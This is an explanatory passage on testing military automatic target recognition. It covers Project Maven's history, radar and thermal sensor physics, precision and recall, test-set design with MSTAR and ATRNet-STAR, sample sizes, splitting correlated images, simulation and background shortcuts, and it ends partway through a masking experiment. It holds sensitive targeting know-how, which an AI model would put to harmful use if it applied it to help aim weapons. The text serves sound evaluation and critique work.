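# Testing and relying on machine recognition of vehicles and aircraft in military sensor imagery

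## How a sensor image becomes a label on an analyst's screen

Automatic target recognition software finds objects of military interest in photographs, drone video, heat images and radar images from aircraft and satellites, and assigns each object a type. The analyst sees a box or a dot on a screen with a name beside it, such as "tank" or "T-72", and often a score, and then has to decide whether to believe the name. An error at any of the several steps between the sensor and the screen can produce a wrong label that looks just like a correct one.

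*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins its history of automatic recognition in radar imagery with Seasat-A, a 1978 satellite, and credits the first system design to Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, in 1993. Older systems relied on measurements that engineers chose by hand. Most current ones are neural networks, which derive their own rules from large numbers of labelled example images. These systems are hard to test because nobody wrote the rules down, so testers cannot read them to find out where they stop working.

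### Project Maven and the shortage of attention

The best-known programme of this kind began because the US military had too few people to watch its drone video. On 26 April 2017 the US deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a memo that ordered a small team to bring "object detection, classification, and alerts" to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Allen (2017), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that December, estimated that a single drone produced many terabytes a day. A team working around the clock got through only a fraction of that, and nobody looked at most of the rest. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book tells the project's history, describes a case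 in which five people stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot.

Manson also told Dzieza (2026), in *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, an interview for The Verge, that analysts sometimes got through "as little as 4 percent of the collection". This is a low point, not an average, and she does not say which feeds or year it refers to or what counted as analysing, so the figure is decent evidence that analysts' attention was scarce but a poor measure of how scarce it was.

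Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), which covered a speech by Project Maven's director, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, described hiring 1,000 more analysts to close the gap as neither realistic nor feasible. Col. Drew Cukor, who ran the project day to day, hoped instead that each analyst would do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

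Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a map-based command platform from Palantir. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Every branch of the US military has the system and NATO has used a version since spring 2025, according to Manson (2026), *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. Since 1 October 2026, authorized Marines at any echelon of the listed commands have been able to get an account, according to Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

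### What each sensor records

An optical camera records reflected sunlight. Its images look like ordinary aerial photographs, so people find them easy to check, but the camera is of little use at night and of no use when cloud blocks its view.

A thermal infrared camera records the heat radiation that objects give off, so it works in the dark. Objects stand out in its images when their temperature differs from that of their surroundings. A tank with its engine running looks bright against cool ground. After a night with the engine off, the same tank may look darker than the soil around it. Around dawn and dusk, when metal and ground pass through the same temperature, it can disappear almost completely. Thick cloud blocks thermal cameras.

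Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) supplies its own illumination and works by day or night and through cloud. The aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it flies and records the strength and timing of the echoes. A computer then combines the echoes from along the flight path as though one very long antenna had received them. In the resulting image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, on a grainy background that radar engineers call speckle. Zhou and colleagues give this gap between radar echoes and visual appearance as a main reason for building automated methods, since people find the images hard to read. It also leaves an analyst with less visual evidence for checking a SAR label.

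Along the beam, the smallest separation the radar can resolve is $c/(2B)$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $B$ is the bandwidth of the pulse, so a bandwidth of 500 MHz gives a resolution of 0.3 metres. Across the beam, it is $\lambda/(2\Delta\theta)$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $\Delta\theta$ is the angle through which the sensor moves around the scene while it collects. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a resolution of 0.3 metres requires an angle of about three degrees. A tank hull measuring 7 by 3.5 metres then covers roughly 23 by 12 image cells, and the classifier can use only those cells and the tank's shadow.

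### Why a vehicle's radar signature changes with angle

Radar images of a tank can change abruptly with viewing angle, whereas photographs change smoothly. The abrupt changes have several causes that all act at once.

Flat steel behaves like a mirror at these wavelengths. A side plate two metres long returns a strong echo when the radar faces it squarely, and almost none when the angle is off by half a degree. Corners, where two or three plates meet, return the pulse over a wide range of angles, but the bright point disappears when the turret or hull blocks the pulse.

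Echoes from two reflecting points inside one image cell also interfere, adding up or cancelling depending on the difference in the points' distances from the radar. The pulse covers that difference twice, so changing it by a quarter of a wavelength, 7.5 mm here, is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation. If the points sit 20 cm apart across the beam, turning the vehicle by only about two degrees produces this change.

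An object's radar image depends on the azimuth, which is the side from which the sensor views the object, and on the depression angle, which is how steeply the beam points down. A vehicle 2.4 metres high casts a radar shadow nine metres long at a depression angle of 15 degrees and 2.4 metres long at 45 degrees. Radar also places each echo by its distance from the sensor. The top of a turret is closer to an overhead sensor than the ground beneath it, so it shifts towards the sensor in the image.

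A turned turret or an open hatch also rearranges the points, even though the vehicle type is the same. A target library, the set of types and views that a classifier has learned from or compares against, therefore needs many views of every type. A tank seen from an angle missing from the library can look more like some other vehicle than like its own entries.

### One image through the pipeline

In an invented example with realistic numbers, an aircraft maps a square of ground six kilometres on a side at a resolution of 0.3 metres. An armoured unit has dispersed across the area, and one of its tanks stands beside a tree line.

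**Collection and image formation.** The radar echoes are processed into an image of 20,000 by 20,000 cells. Errors in the aircraft's record of its own path blur the image, and a tank that moves during collection appears smeared and in the wrong place.

At one byte per cell, the image takes up 400 megabytes. Either the aircraft compresses it before sending, which loses some fine detail, or an on-board processor selects what seems worth sending.

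The classical radar design that Zhou and colleagues describe splits detection into two stages. A fast pre-screener discards ground that obviously holds no target, often by comparing each cell's brightness with that of its neighbours. A slower discriminator then tries to separate real targets from bright natural clutter. The remaining candidates are stored as chips, small images each cut out around one object. In this scene, the pre-screener might pass 1,000 chips.

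The classifier gives each chip, the small image cut out around a detected object, a score for every type in its library. The software normally displays the type with the highest score, so a bright cluster by the tree line might be labeled "tank, 0.91". Newer networks often do detection and classification in one pass, which is faster but makes it harder to tell which step failed.

**Matching with other reports.** A label needs map coordinates before anyone can compare it with other reports. In Maven's first fielded version, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the algorithm found objects in video from ScanEagle drones, and a separate Navy and Marine Corps tool, Minotaur, worked out their coordinates. Today's platform puts detections alongside intercepted signals, other imagery and existing databases; Bateman and Manson mention 179 data feeds. More sources can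 expose a wrong label, but they can also introduce errors. In her interview with Dzieza, Manson gives the example of the 1999 American strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States attributed the strike to a map that still showed the embassy at its old address, a mistake that even perfect image recognition would not have corrected.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a display with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. In Somalia, an early test site, the markers flickered because the software examined each video frame separately and would find an object in one frame and lose it in the next. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the flickering and the number of detections distracted analysts so much that they soon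 stopped using the software. The developers also had to choose between marking objects with an outline and with a filled blob, because a blob could cover a possible weapon on a person's shoulder.

The analyst accepts the label, rejects it, or asks for another look, perhaps with a different sensor. The screen shows the tank as a yellow box with a number on it. The image cells, the viewing angle and the other vehicle types that scored nearly as high may take several clicks to find or may no longer be available.

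### From "something is there" to "it is hostile"

People use "recognise" for at least four different claims, and a system that is good at one may be hopeless at the next.

Software can detect an object from a handful of bright cells, because the object only has to stand out from its background. To name the object's class (tank, truck, aircraft), the software needs its size and proportions. Naming the exact type means separating objects of nearly the same size and shape, so the software has to rely on the arrangement of details a few cells across. Zhou and colleagues give the example of telling a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330, which is relatively easy because the A330 is much larger. Two models of tank can be harder to tell apart because they can share a hull.

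Judging whether an object is hostile takes different evidence, most of which is not in the image. Russia and Ukraine both operate the T-72, so even a correct type label does not show whose tank it is. The tank may also be a wreck. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms in use in Ukraine could not pick out tanks that had lost their turrets, and so were useless for assessing damage. The decision to attack also has a legal side. When US forces passed Maven-assisted locations to Ukraine in 2022, they called them "points of interest", reserving "target" for something that had been through a formal process. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that the information passed on often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location.

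Errors accumulate along this chain. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system detects 90 percent of tanks, gets the class right for 90 percent of those, and gets the type right for 80 percent of what remains. If other intelligence then settles the allegiance correctly 90 percent of the time, all four steps are correct for about 58 percent of the tanks. A developer can therefore honestly report "90 percent" for a single step, even though an analyst who needs all four gets a much lower rate.

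### When the link is narrower than the image

Attention and the radio link both limit how much imagery anybody can use. In the invented case, a single 400-megabyte image takes five minutes and twenty seconds to send over a link of 10 megabits per second. If the aircraft does the recognition itself and sends only the 78 chips it flags, each 128 cells on a side, transmission takes about one second. Sending only the labels, at 100 bytes each for a type, a score and a position, takes less than a hundredth of a second.

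Making this selection on board is obviously attractive, and there is obvious pressure to accept it. But the on-board computer has limited memory and power, and Zhou and colleagues count these limits among the basic requirements for airborne and satellite systems. The software that makes the selection may well be a smaller and weaker model than a ground station could run.

Networks on the ground can also be a bottleneck. In a 2026 Fresh Air episode archived under the title of its film review, *'Sueño Perro' pulls from the unused scraps of Iñárritu's groundbreaking film*, Manson described eight-second delays in Maven during the early support to Ukraine. The data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times, and some packets never arrived.

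The analyst loses context. A chip 128 cells wide covers 38 metres of ground. It may show the tank and a little of the tree line, but it will not show the tracks leading to the tank, the nine similar shapes in a row that would suggest a scrapyard, or the farm across the road. An analyst given only a label cannot see whether the object looks like a tank, and can only judge whether a tank would be plausible there. Images of tanks that the on-board software missed stay on the aircraft, so an analyst reviewing flagged images will not see them.

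### Counting right and wrong labels

Suppose now that somebody drives out and establishes what each of the 1,000 chips in the invented scene really shows.

| What the chip shows | Flagged as a tank | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Anything else | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the software flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are real targets, here 40 of 78, or 51 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the software flags, here 38 of 950, or 4 percent. Radar engineers often give the false alarm rate per unit of area instead, which here is about one false flag per square kilometre.

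The software can have a false alarm rate of 4 percent and still be wrong in about half of its flags on the same images, because non-targets outnumber tanks by 19 to 1. Overall accuracy is also misleading here. The software gets 952 of 1,000 chips right, but a program that never flagged anything would get 950 right.

The table counts only the chips that the pre-screener let through. If there were 60 tanks on the ground and the pre-screener dropped ten of them, recall from the ground to the screen would be 40 of 60, or 67 percent, but the table would not show this.

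All of these numbers depend on the data used to produce them. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use, and it can change every cell of the table even when the software stays the same. Maven's developers encountered this early. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough over desert could hardly recognise anything in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. In Ukraine, snow caused the problem. The team collected new satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain their models. Detection recovered, but not immediately, and the war was already under way.

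## Stating the task and building a test set that matches it

The Maven algorithms worked over desert but failed in the Philippines, where the terrain and objects were new to them. A phrase like "recognises tanks" does not specify such conditions, so no test can confirm or refute it. El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, describe a range of problems that are all called automatic target recognition. At the easy end, the software classifies a known signature against a well-understood background. At the hard end, the signature varies greatly with the object's pose and state, and a complex scene may hide part of it. Zhou and colleagues say a recogniser should be accurate in cluttered scenes, generalise to new types and sensors, and be robust to noise, jamming and changes of pose. These goals are sensible, but they have no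 numerical thresholds, so a test cannot show that a system has failed to meet them.

### A claim that a test can refute

For an invented T-72 recogniser, a testable claim might read:

> The software correctly labels at least 90 percent of the T-72s that reach the classifier, and mislabels no more than 1 percent of T-62s, BMP-2s, bulldozers and heavy lorries as T-72s. These rates apply to X-band SAR images (wavelength about 3 cm) with a resolution of 0.3 metres, taken between April and October from any side of the vehicle, at depression angles of 15 to 45 degrees, over grassland, bare soil and the edges of woods.

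The claim covers only tanks "that reach the classifier", so it needs a companion claim about detection to account for tanks the pre-screener has already dropped. It has two error rates because a missed tank and a bulldozer labelled as a tank do different kinds of harm. Every condition in the claim requires test images. If the buyer wants it to cover December as well, someone has to collect images in December.

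The list of look-alikes needs the closest scrutiny, because even a poor classifier can score well if they are easy to tell from the target. Success at distinguishing a T-72 from a lorry is weak evidence that a classifier can distinguish a T-72 from a T-62.

*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a test kit from the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which the user must make these choices explicitly. Each test "mission" specifies the targets, the confusers (objects of no interest that resemble targets), the kind of background, the share of each and the number of images. In the hardest ready-made mission, 40 percent of the 120 images show targets, 30 percent show a truck, a bulldozer or Slicy (a reference object built from simple geometric shapes), and the rest show small buildings and other isolated man-made objects.

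The background chips came from running a pre-screener over 100 full radar scenes. About 1,160 chips looked enough like targets to pass. This is the right way to choose non-targets, because random patches of grass would be too easy to classify, and in use the pre-screener would remove most of them before they reached the classifier.

A test set also needs written records of what it contains. In November 2000 a Pentagon office asked a working group on target recognition to write guidelines for officially approved test problems. *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* (Merle, Reynolds and colleagues, 2002) includes comprehensive documentation of the data in its definition of such a problem. Without that documentation, nobody can later work out which conditions a good score covers.

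### Target, scene and sensor

An image's operating conditions are the states of the target, scene and sensor when it is taken. Most of the field uses a scheme from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US military research programme of the 1990s. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists the variations that the programme's software was meant to handle. Wise and colleagues sorted such conditions into three groups.

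| Group | What varies | What the T-72 claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Type, version, individual vehicle, turret position, open hatches, fuel drums, added armour | Whether the claim covers every version of the T-72, with the turret in any position |
| Scene | Ground, season, trees or buildings that hide the vehicle or add echoes of their own | How much of the tank a tree may cover |
| Sensor | Depression angle, azimuth, squint (how far forward or back the radar looks), band, polarisation, noise | Which squint angles and which polarisation |

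The right-hand column shows that even a fairly careful claim is incomplete. The conditions also combine, so a tank with eight turret positions, a hatch that is open or shut, and fuel drums that are on or off has 32 states for each sensor position. El-Darymli and colleagues call this a "combinatorial explosion" and warn that it can overwhelm classifiers that work from measured features alone.

Keydel and colleagues argued that software that matches new images against measured ones can handle only the situations in its reference set, whereas software with a physical model of the target could predict how it should look in a situation nobody had recorded. Most current neural networks are of the first kind, so the contents of their training set matter a great deal.

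Standard operating conditions are test conditions close to those of training, and extended operating conditions differ from the training conditions in a stated way. According to Shaya's *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), Ross and colleagues described the usual MSTAR protocols in 1998. In the standard test, the classifier trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) includes two extended tests that also use training images taken at 17 degrees. One tests four vehicle types at 30 degrees, and the other tests three types at angles up to 45 degrees.

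*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 50 different set-ups in which researchers have used MSTAR. A score on MSTAR is therefore meaningful only if the set-up is specified.

### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

The public MSTAR images were collected near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. They show ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 and T-62 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer, plus Slicy. Each vehicle is in the middle of its image, and most are on similar grass. According to Liu and colleagues, more than half of studies of SAR target recognition still rely on this set. Networks now score about 99 percent on its standard test.

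ATRNet-STAR, from China's National University of Defense Technology, is an attempt to replace it. A drone carried the radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, sandstone terrain, woodland and bare soil. Eight people spent six months collecting the data, then 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months on the annotation.

| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle types | 10 military | 40 civilian: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks, 4 special vehicles |
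| Distinct vehicle images | 14,557 | 97,375 |
| Ground | Grass, mostly at one location | Five scenes |
| Depression angles | 15, 17, 30, 45 degrees | 15, 30, 45, 60 degrees |
| Bands | X | X and Ku (a shorter wavelength) |
| Polarisations | One | Four |
| Resolution | 0.3 m | 0.12–0.15 m |
| Vehicle position | Centred | Randomly offset |

ATRNet-STAR's advertised size is 194,324 images. Shaya points out that this figure counts each image twice, once in map-like ground coordinates and once in the radar's own slanted coordinates. The dataset has 97,375 distinct images.

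A less familiar weakness of MSTAR is that it contains only 22 individual vehicles, whose serial numbers Wise and colleagues list. Eleven are T-72s, which supply 46 percent of the vehicle images, and three are BMP-2s. Each of the other eight types is represented by one vehicle. A classifier that labels every BTR-70 image in MSTAR correctly has therefore recognised one particular BTR-70, with its own dents and stowage, and the data cannot show whether it would recognise another.

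Six of the ten types appear only at 15 and 17 degrees, so the tests at steeper angles use few types. Vehicles with turned turrets or open hatches do not appear at 15 or 17 degrees, so nobody can use the public images to measure how an open hatch affects results in the standard test.

### What a bus can show about a tank

The same physics governs radar images of buses and tanks, so ATRNet-STAR can show how a recognition method copes when the ground, the angle or the band changes. A method's failures on this dataset are better evidence of how it will perform on military vehicles than its successes are, because the data were collected under easy conditions. Liu and colleagues knew what every vehicle was, parked the vehicles well apart and did not try to hide them. If a method cannot recognise those vehicles when the setting changes from sandstone to a city, there is little reason to expect it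 to do better with tanks whose crews are trying to hide.

Success on ATRNet-STAR carries over less well to military vehicles. Its civilian types range from a mini car to heavy trucks and differ greatly in size, whereas two types of tank may share a hull. None of the civilian vehicles has reactive armour or a turret that can face any direction. ATRNet-STAR's finer resolution also puts at least four times as many image cells on an object as MSTAR's does, so the small details a classifier uses in ATRNet-STAR may not be visible at 0.3 metres.

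Some evidence suggests that what a network learns from civilian vehicles is useful elsewhere. Liu and colleagues trained networks on ATRNet-STAR and then fine-tuned them on five images per type from other collections. The initial training helped with other ground vehicles and with aircraft, though hardly at all with ships. Civilian data is therefore a reasonable place to start and to compare methods. But it does not provide an error rate for any military type, so a buyer who needs to know how often the software confuses a T-72 with a T-62 has to test it on images of both.

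### How many images a claim needs

Suppose that a classifier makes no errors on $n$ test images. If its true error rate is $p$ and the images are independent trials, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester needs about 300 images with no mistakes to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. The hardest AdaptSAPS mission has 48 targets, so even a perfect score would not rule out an error rate of about 6 percent.

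Few real systems complete such a test without an error. With one error the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to about 6.3/n, so the same 1 percent claim requires about 475 or 630 images. Good systems also often fail a test that allows no errors. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the claimed limit, has only a 22 percent chance of classifying 300 images without an error. It is better to plan a larger test that allows a few errors, and to fix the number allowed beforehand.

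The number of sets of 300 the tester needs depends on how the claim is worded. For example, four depression angles, 12 azimuth sectors of 30 degrees each, five scenes and two bands combine into $4 \times 12 \times 5 \times 2 = 480$ cells.

| What the claim promises | Error-free images needed per vehicle type |
|---|---|
| Below 1 percent on average over a stated mix of conditions | 300 |
| Below 1 percent for each angle, sector, scene and band taken singly | 3,600 |
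| Below 1 percent for each pairing of depression angle and azimuth sector | 14,400 |
| Below 1 percent in each of the 480 cells | 144,000 |

The second row works because each image counts towards several conditions. If the tester spreads 3,600 images evenly over the cells, each azimuth sector gets 300, each scene gets 720, each depression angle gets 900 and each band gets 1,800.

The average error rate claimed in the first row can hide much higher error rates in some cells. Suppose the classifier is perfect in 456 cells and wrong 20 percent of the time in the other 24. If the cells are equally common, its average error rate is exactly 1 percent, but an analyst whose only image of the day falls in one of those 24 cells has a one in five chance of getting a wrong label.

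ATRNet-STAR has about 2,400 images per type, or five per cell. These figures overstate the number of radar looks, because four images usually show the same look in four polarisations. Only 24,361 images use the most common polarisation, which gives roughly 610 looks per type, or barely more than one per cell. In the sandstone scene, the total works out at exactly one look for each combination of type, depression angle, azimuth step and band. One correct answer in one trial gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the error rate.

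Many cells are also empty. The city images use only X band, and only 11 of the 40 types appear in woodland and on bare soil, so half of the 480 cells are empty for the other 29 types. The dataset is still good for comparing methods across 40 types, which takes far fewer images than certifying one type in every condition. But filling every cell for all 40 types would take 5.76 million images, or about 30 years of flying at the original crew's pace. No armed force will do this, so every real claim is either an average across cells or leaves some cells out.

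### Splitting the images

The arithmetic above assumes independent images, but images from one radar collection are far from independent. A typical MSTAR vehicle has 274 images at 15 degrees, spread around the full circle, so neighbouring views are about 1.3 degrees apart. At this wavelength and resolution, the radar gathers echoes over an arc of about three degrees for each image, so the arcs of neighbouring views overlap by more than half. Some bright points will flicker from one view to the next, but the vehicle and its shadow barely change, and the ground and the weather may not have changed at all.

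Developers often split such a collection by assigning images at random to a training set and a test set. The main standard test in ATRNet-STAR does this, with 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. If each image is assigned independently, the chance that the other three polarisations of a test image are also in the test set is $0.3^3$, or 2.7 percent. For the other 97 percent of test images, the network has trained on at least one image of the same vehicle, taken at the same moment from the same angle. Shaya refuses to re-split images at random because views at neighbouring azimuths are near-duplicates, which is a closely related problem. His objection applies equally to the official random split, which his experiments use unchanged.

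The standard MSTAR test avoids the crudest version of this problem by training on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and testing on images taken at 15, but it uses the same vehicles in both sets. Shaya counts 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images, and the lists in Wise and colleagues add up to exactly these totals if the same 14 vehicles appear in both sets.

Statisticians have a rough correction for grouped data. If $n$ images come in groups of $m$, they are worth about

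$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images, where $\rho$ measures how strongly errors within a group go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). With an invented but plausible $\rho$ of 0.8, 300 images made up of 75 looks in four polarisations are worth about 88, and a clean run then supports a bound of 3.4 percent instead of 1 percent. With a $\rho$ of only 0.1, 274 views of a single vehicle are worth about ten. A tester with only one BTR-70 cannot even estimate $\rho$, because nothing in the data shows how much BTR-70s differ from one another.

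The remedy is to keep related images together, either all in the training set or all in the test set. Related images include all polarisations and processed versions of a look, as well as neighbouring views. If the claim is about a vehicle type, all images of each individual vehicle have to stay together too. The starting point suggested in AdaptSAPS applies this rule strictly. The system trains on 72 images of a single T-72 and is then shown other T-72s, some with fuel drums or reactive armour.

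It is best to hold out a whole collection, because many conditions change at once between collections. The soil may be wetter and the grass longer, the radar's calibration may differ slightly, and the crew may park the vehicles elsewhere. A split within one collection inadvertently keeps all of these constant. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) uses radar images of nine vehicle types taken in March and July 2022. In one of its tests, the network is trained on the July images at depression angles of 31 and 45 degrees and tested on the March images at the same angles.

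This imitates use much better, but it is still one comparison, so if accuracy falls, the tester cannot tell whether the season or some change in the radar caused the drop. If the claim is about future collections, the number of independent trials is the number of collections, however many thousand images each contains. With five collections, the tester can at least train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each has been the test set once. If the results range from 60 to 90 percent, a commander will find all five more useful than their average.

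Somebody other than the developer should keep the test images. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) lists a better understanding of independence among the lessons from three years of regular independent evaluations. The public MSTAR images can no longer provide an independent test, because every developer has had them for decades. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a network on the same 300 images, and each version has a true accuracy of 90 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the best version, which the team will publish, will score about 93 percent by luck alone.

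The software should also receive the test images without labels that could help it identify the vehicles. AdaptSAPS removes the answers from the image files, and its users are asked not to exploit their knowledge of site, time, latitude or longitude. A network that learned which vehicles stood at which site could score well without recognizing the vehicles themselves.

### Filling gaps with simulated images

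Simulation can fill cells that are too expensive to measure. The software traces radar rays as they bounce off a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle, then combines the echoes into an image for any azimuth and depression angle the tester chooses. A tester can simulate a full circle of turret positions in an afternoon. One public dataset, SAMPLE, pairs measured MSTAR images with simulated images of the same vehicles.

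Liu and colleagues warn that simulated images still differ from measured ones in the background, the target's echoes and the speckle. They also object to the common practice of imitating a tree or a wall by setting part of the image to zero, because a real obstacle adds its own echoes and casts a shadow. They therefore left simulated noise and simulated occlusion out of their benchmark.

Before relying on the simulator, the tester can check it with matched pairs by running the classifier on measured and simulated images of the same vehicle at the same angles and comparing the results view by view. If the classifier scores 90 percent on both sets but fails on different views, the simulator misrepresents which views are difficult, and its results for an unmeasured angle deserve little trust. If the classifier fails on the same views in both sets, the tester has some reason to trust the simulator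 for conditions close to those in the pairs, such as an angle between two measured ones, but no reason to trust it for snow if all the pairs show grass.

With or without simulation, the tester has to choose which cells to sample. Sampling evenly or at random puts most of the images in cells where the classifier does well. Stephens, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*, compared such uninformed sampling with informed sampling when training and test images differed in azimuth and depression angle. They report that informed sampling is an efficient way to measure the gap between training and test conditions as that gap narrows. Evenly spread samples yield few errors to learn from in that case. A tester might run a small pilot test, see where the errors cluster, and take the remaining images from those cells.

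A sample chosen this way exaggerates the error rate, so the tester has to reweight the results to match expected use. Suppose that hard cells make up 10 percent of expected use, and that the tester takes 1,000 images from them and 1,000 from the easy cells. The classifier gets 20 percent of the hard images wrong and 1 percent of the easy ones. The raw error rate is 10.5 percent, but the rate to expect in use is $0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$ percent. This depends on the guess of 10 percent, which may be badly wrong in a new theatre. If hard cells turn out to make up half of actual use, the error rate there will be 10.5 percent.

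Neither method helps with a condition that nobody listed, or with an enemy vehicle that the tester has never measured and can model only from photographs. A useful test report therefore marks each cell as measured, simulated or untested, and gives the number of separate vehicles and collections behind each measured cell. For the invented T-72 claim, the report might show 300 images of six tanks on summer grass, simulated images of tanks with turned turrets, and no data for the edges of woods. The developer would then have to collect data there or remove woods from the claim.

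## Checking whether the score comes from the vehicle or from its surroundings

A developer could collect images for every condition in the T-72 claim, keep related images together, and still end up with a classifier that recognises the background instead of the vehicle. Training adjusts a neural network until it makes few errors on the labelled examples, and any difference between the classes can help reduce those errors. If all the T-72s stood on wet grass and all the BMP-2s on dry grass, the wetness of the grass would separate the classes as well as the vehicles themselves. A shortcut is a cue like this, which separates the classes in the training data but isn't part of the object. Networks tend to learn shortcuts when they are easier to pick up than the intended cues, and this tendency is called shortcut learning. The test score will not reveal the problem if the test images have the same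 link between vehicle and ground.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

The most famous example of shortcut learning involves tanks, and it probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network classifies every photograph held back from training correctly, then does no better than chance on a new batch. Somebody notices that the tank pictures show cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest show sunny ones.

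In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the number of photographs and which pictures were sunny. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, the network relied on a difference in how a laboratory had developed two rolls of film. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman considered whether the story came from a widely reused image collection, but ruled this out because the story was already in print in 1992.

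The tank story seems to date from the early 1960s. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that after a talk on a tank-detecting network he had suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this. At about that time, Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall were building a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at Philco-Ford. Branwen infers that Fredkin was responding to this project, which is plausible but undocumented. Kanal and Randall's image processing discarded absolute brightness, so their system was unlikely to make the mistake in the story. The Army then classified their final reports, which left nobody to correct the rumour.

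Branwen recommends using real cases instead, and gives one from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose team built a classifier for 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed one box of specimens at a time, and each box held a single class. The bubbles in the alcohol around the specimens formed differently from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that most influenced its output showed that it was relying on the bubbles instead of the insects. If a radar crew parks each vehicle on its own spot and flies around it, a classifier could likewise learn to recognize the ground instead of the vehicle.

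Branwen also thinks that the story exaggerates the danger for modern networks, because developers now even out brightness, vary the training images artificially and start from networks already trained on a huge number of photographs. This argument is reasonable for sunny and cloudy days but less reassuring for radar, because the main network in the experiments described next had all of these protections and still learned from the background.

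### Hiding the vehicle, then hiding the ground

Shaya, in a single-author preprint, checks for this by training the same kind of network on four different inputs:

1. The full chip, as in an ordinary test.
2. The background only. A square centred on the vehicle is blank in every training and test image.
3. The target only. Everything outside that square is blank.
4. The mask position only. The network sees a map of which pixels the square covers, and no radar image at all.

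The square is the same size on every chip, because a close-fitting mask would reveal the vehicle's size. It can still reveal the vehicle's position if the vehicles are off-centre, as they are in ATRNet-STAR, and the fourth run measures how much that helps the network. The chips are blanked in both training and testing, because a network trained only on full chips might fail just because the black square is new to it.

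Each result then has to be compared with chance, which is 10 percent for MSTAR's ten types and 2.5 percent for ATRNet-STAR's 40. MSTAR's test set is uneven, so a stricter comparison is with a program that always answers "BMP-2". Three of the set's 14 vehicles are BMP-2s, and that program would be right about 18 percent of the time.

The figures below are average accuracies, in percent, over three runs of a network called ConvNeXt-Small with different random seeds.

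| What the network saw | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chip | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Target only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Mask position only | not run (vehicles centred) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Chance | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the background-only run on MSTAR, the square covered the middle 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 chip, leaving the network only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch was correct 39.9 percent of the time with a frame only eight pixels wide.

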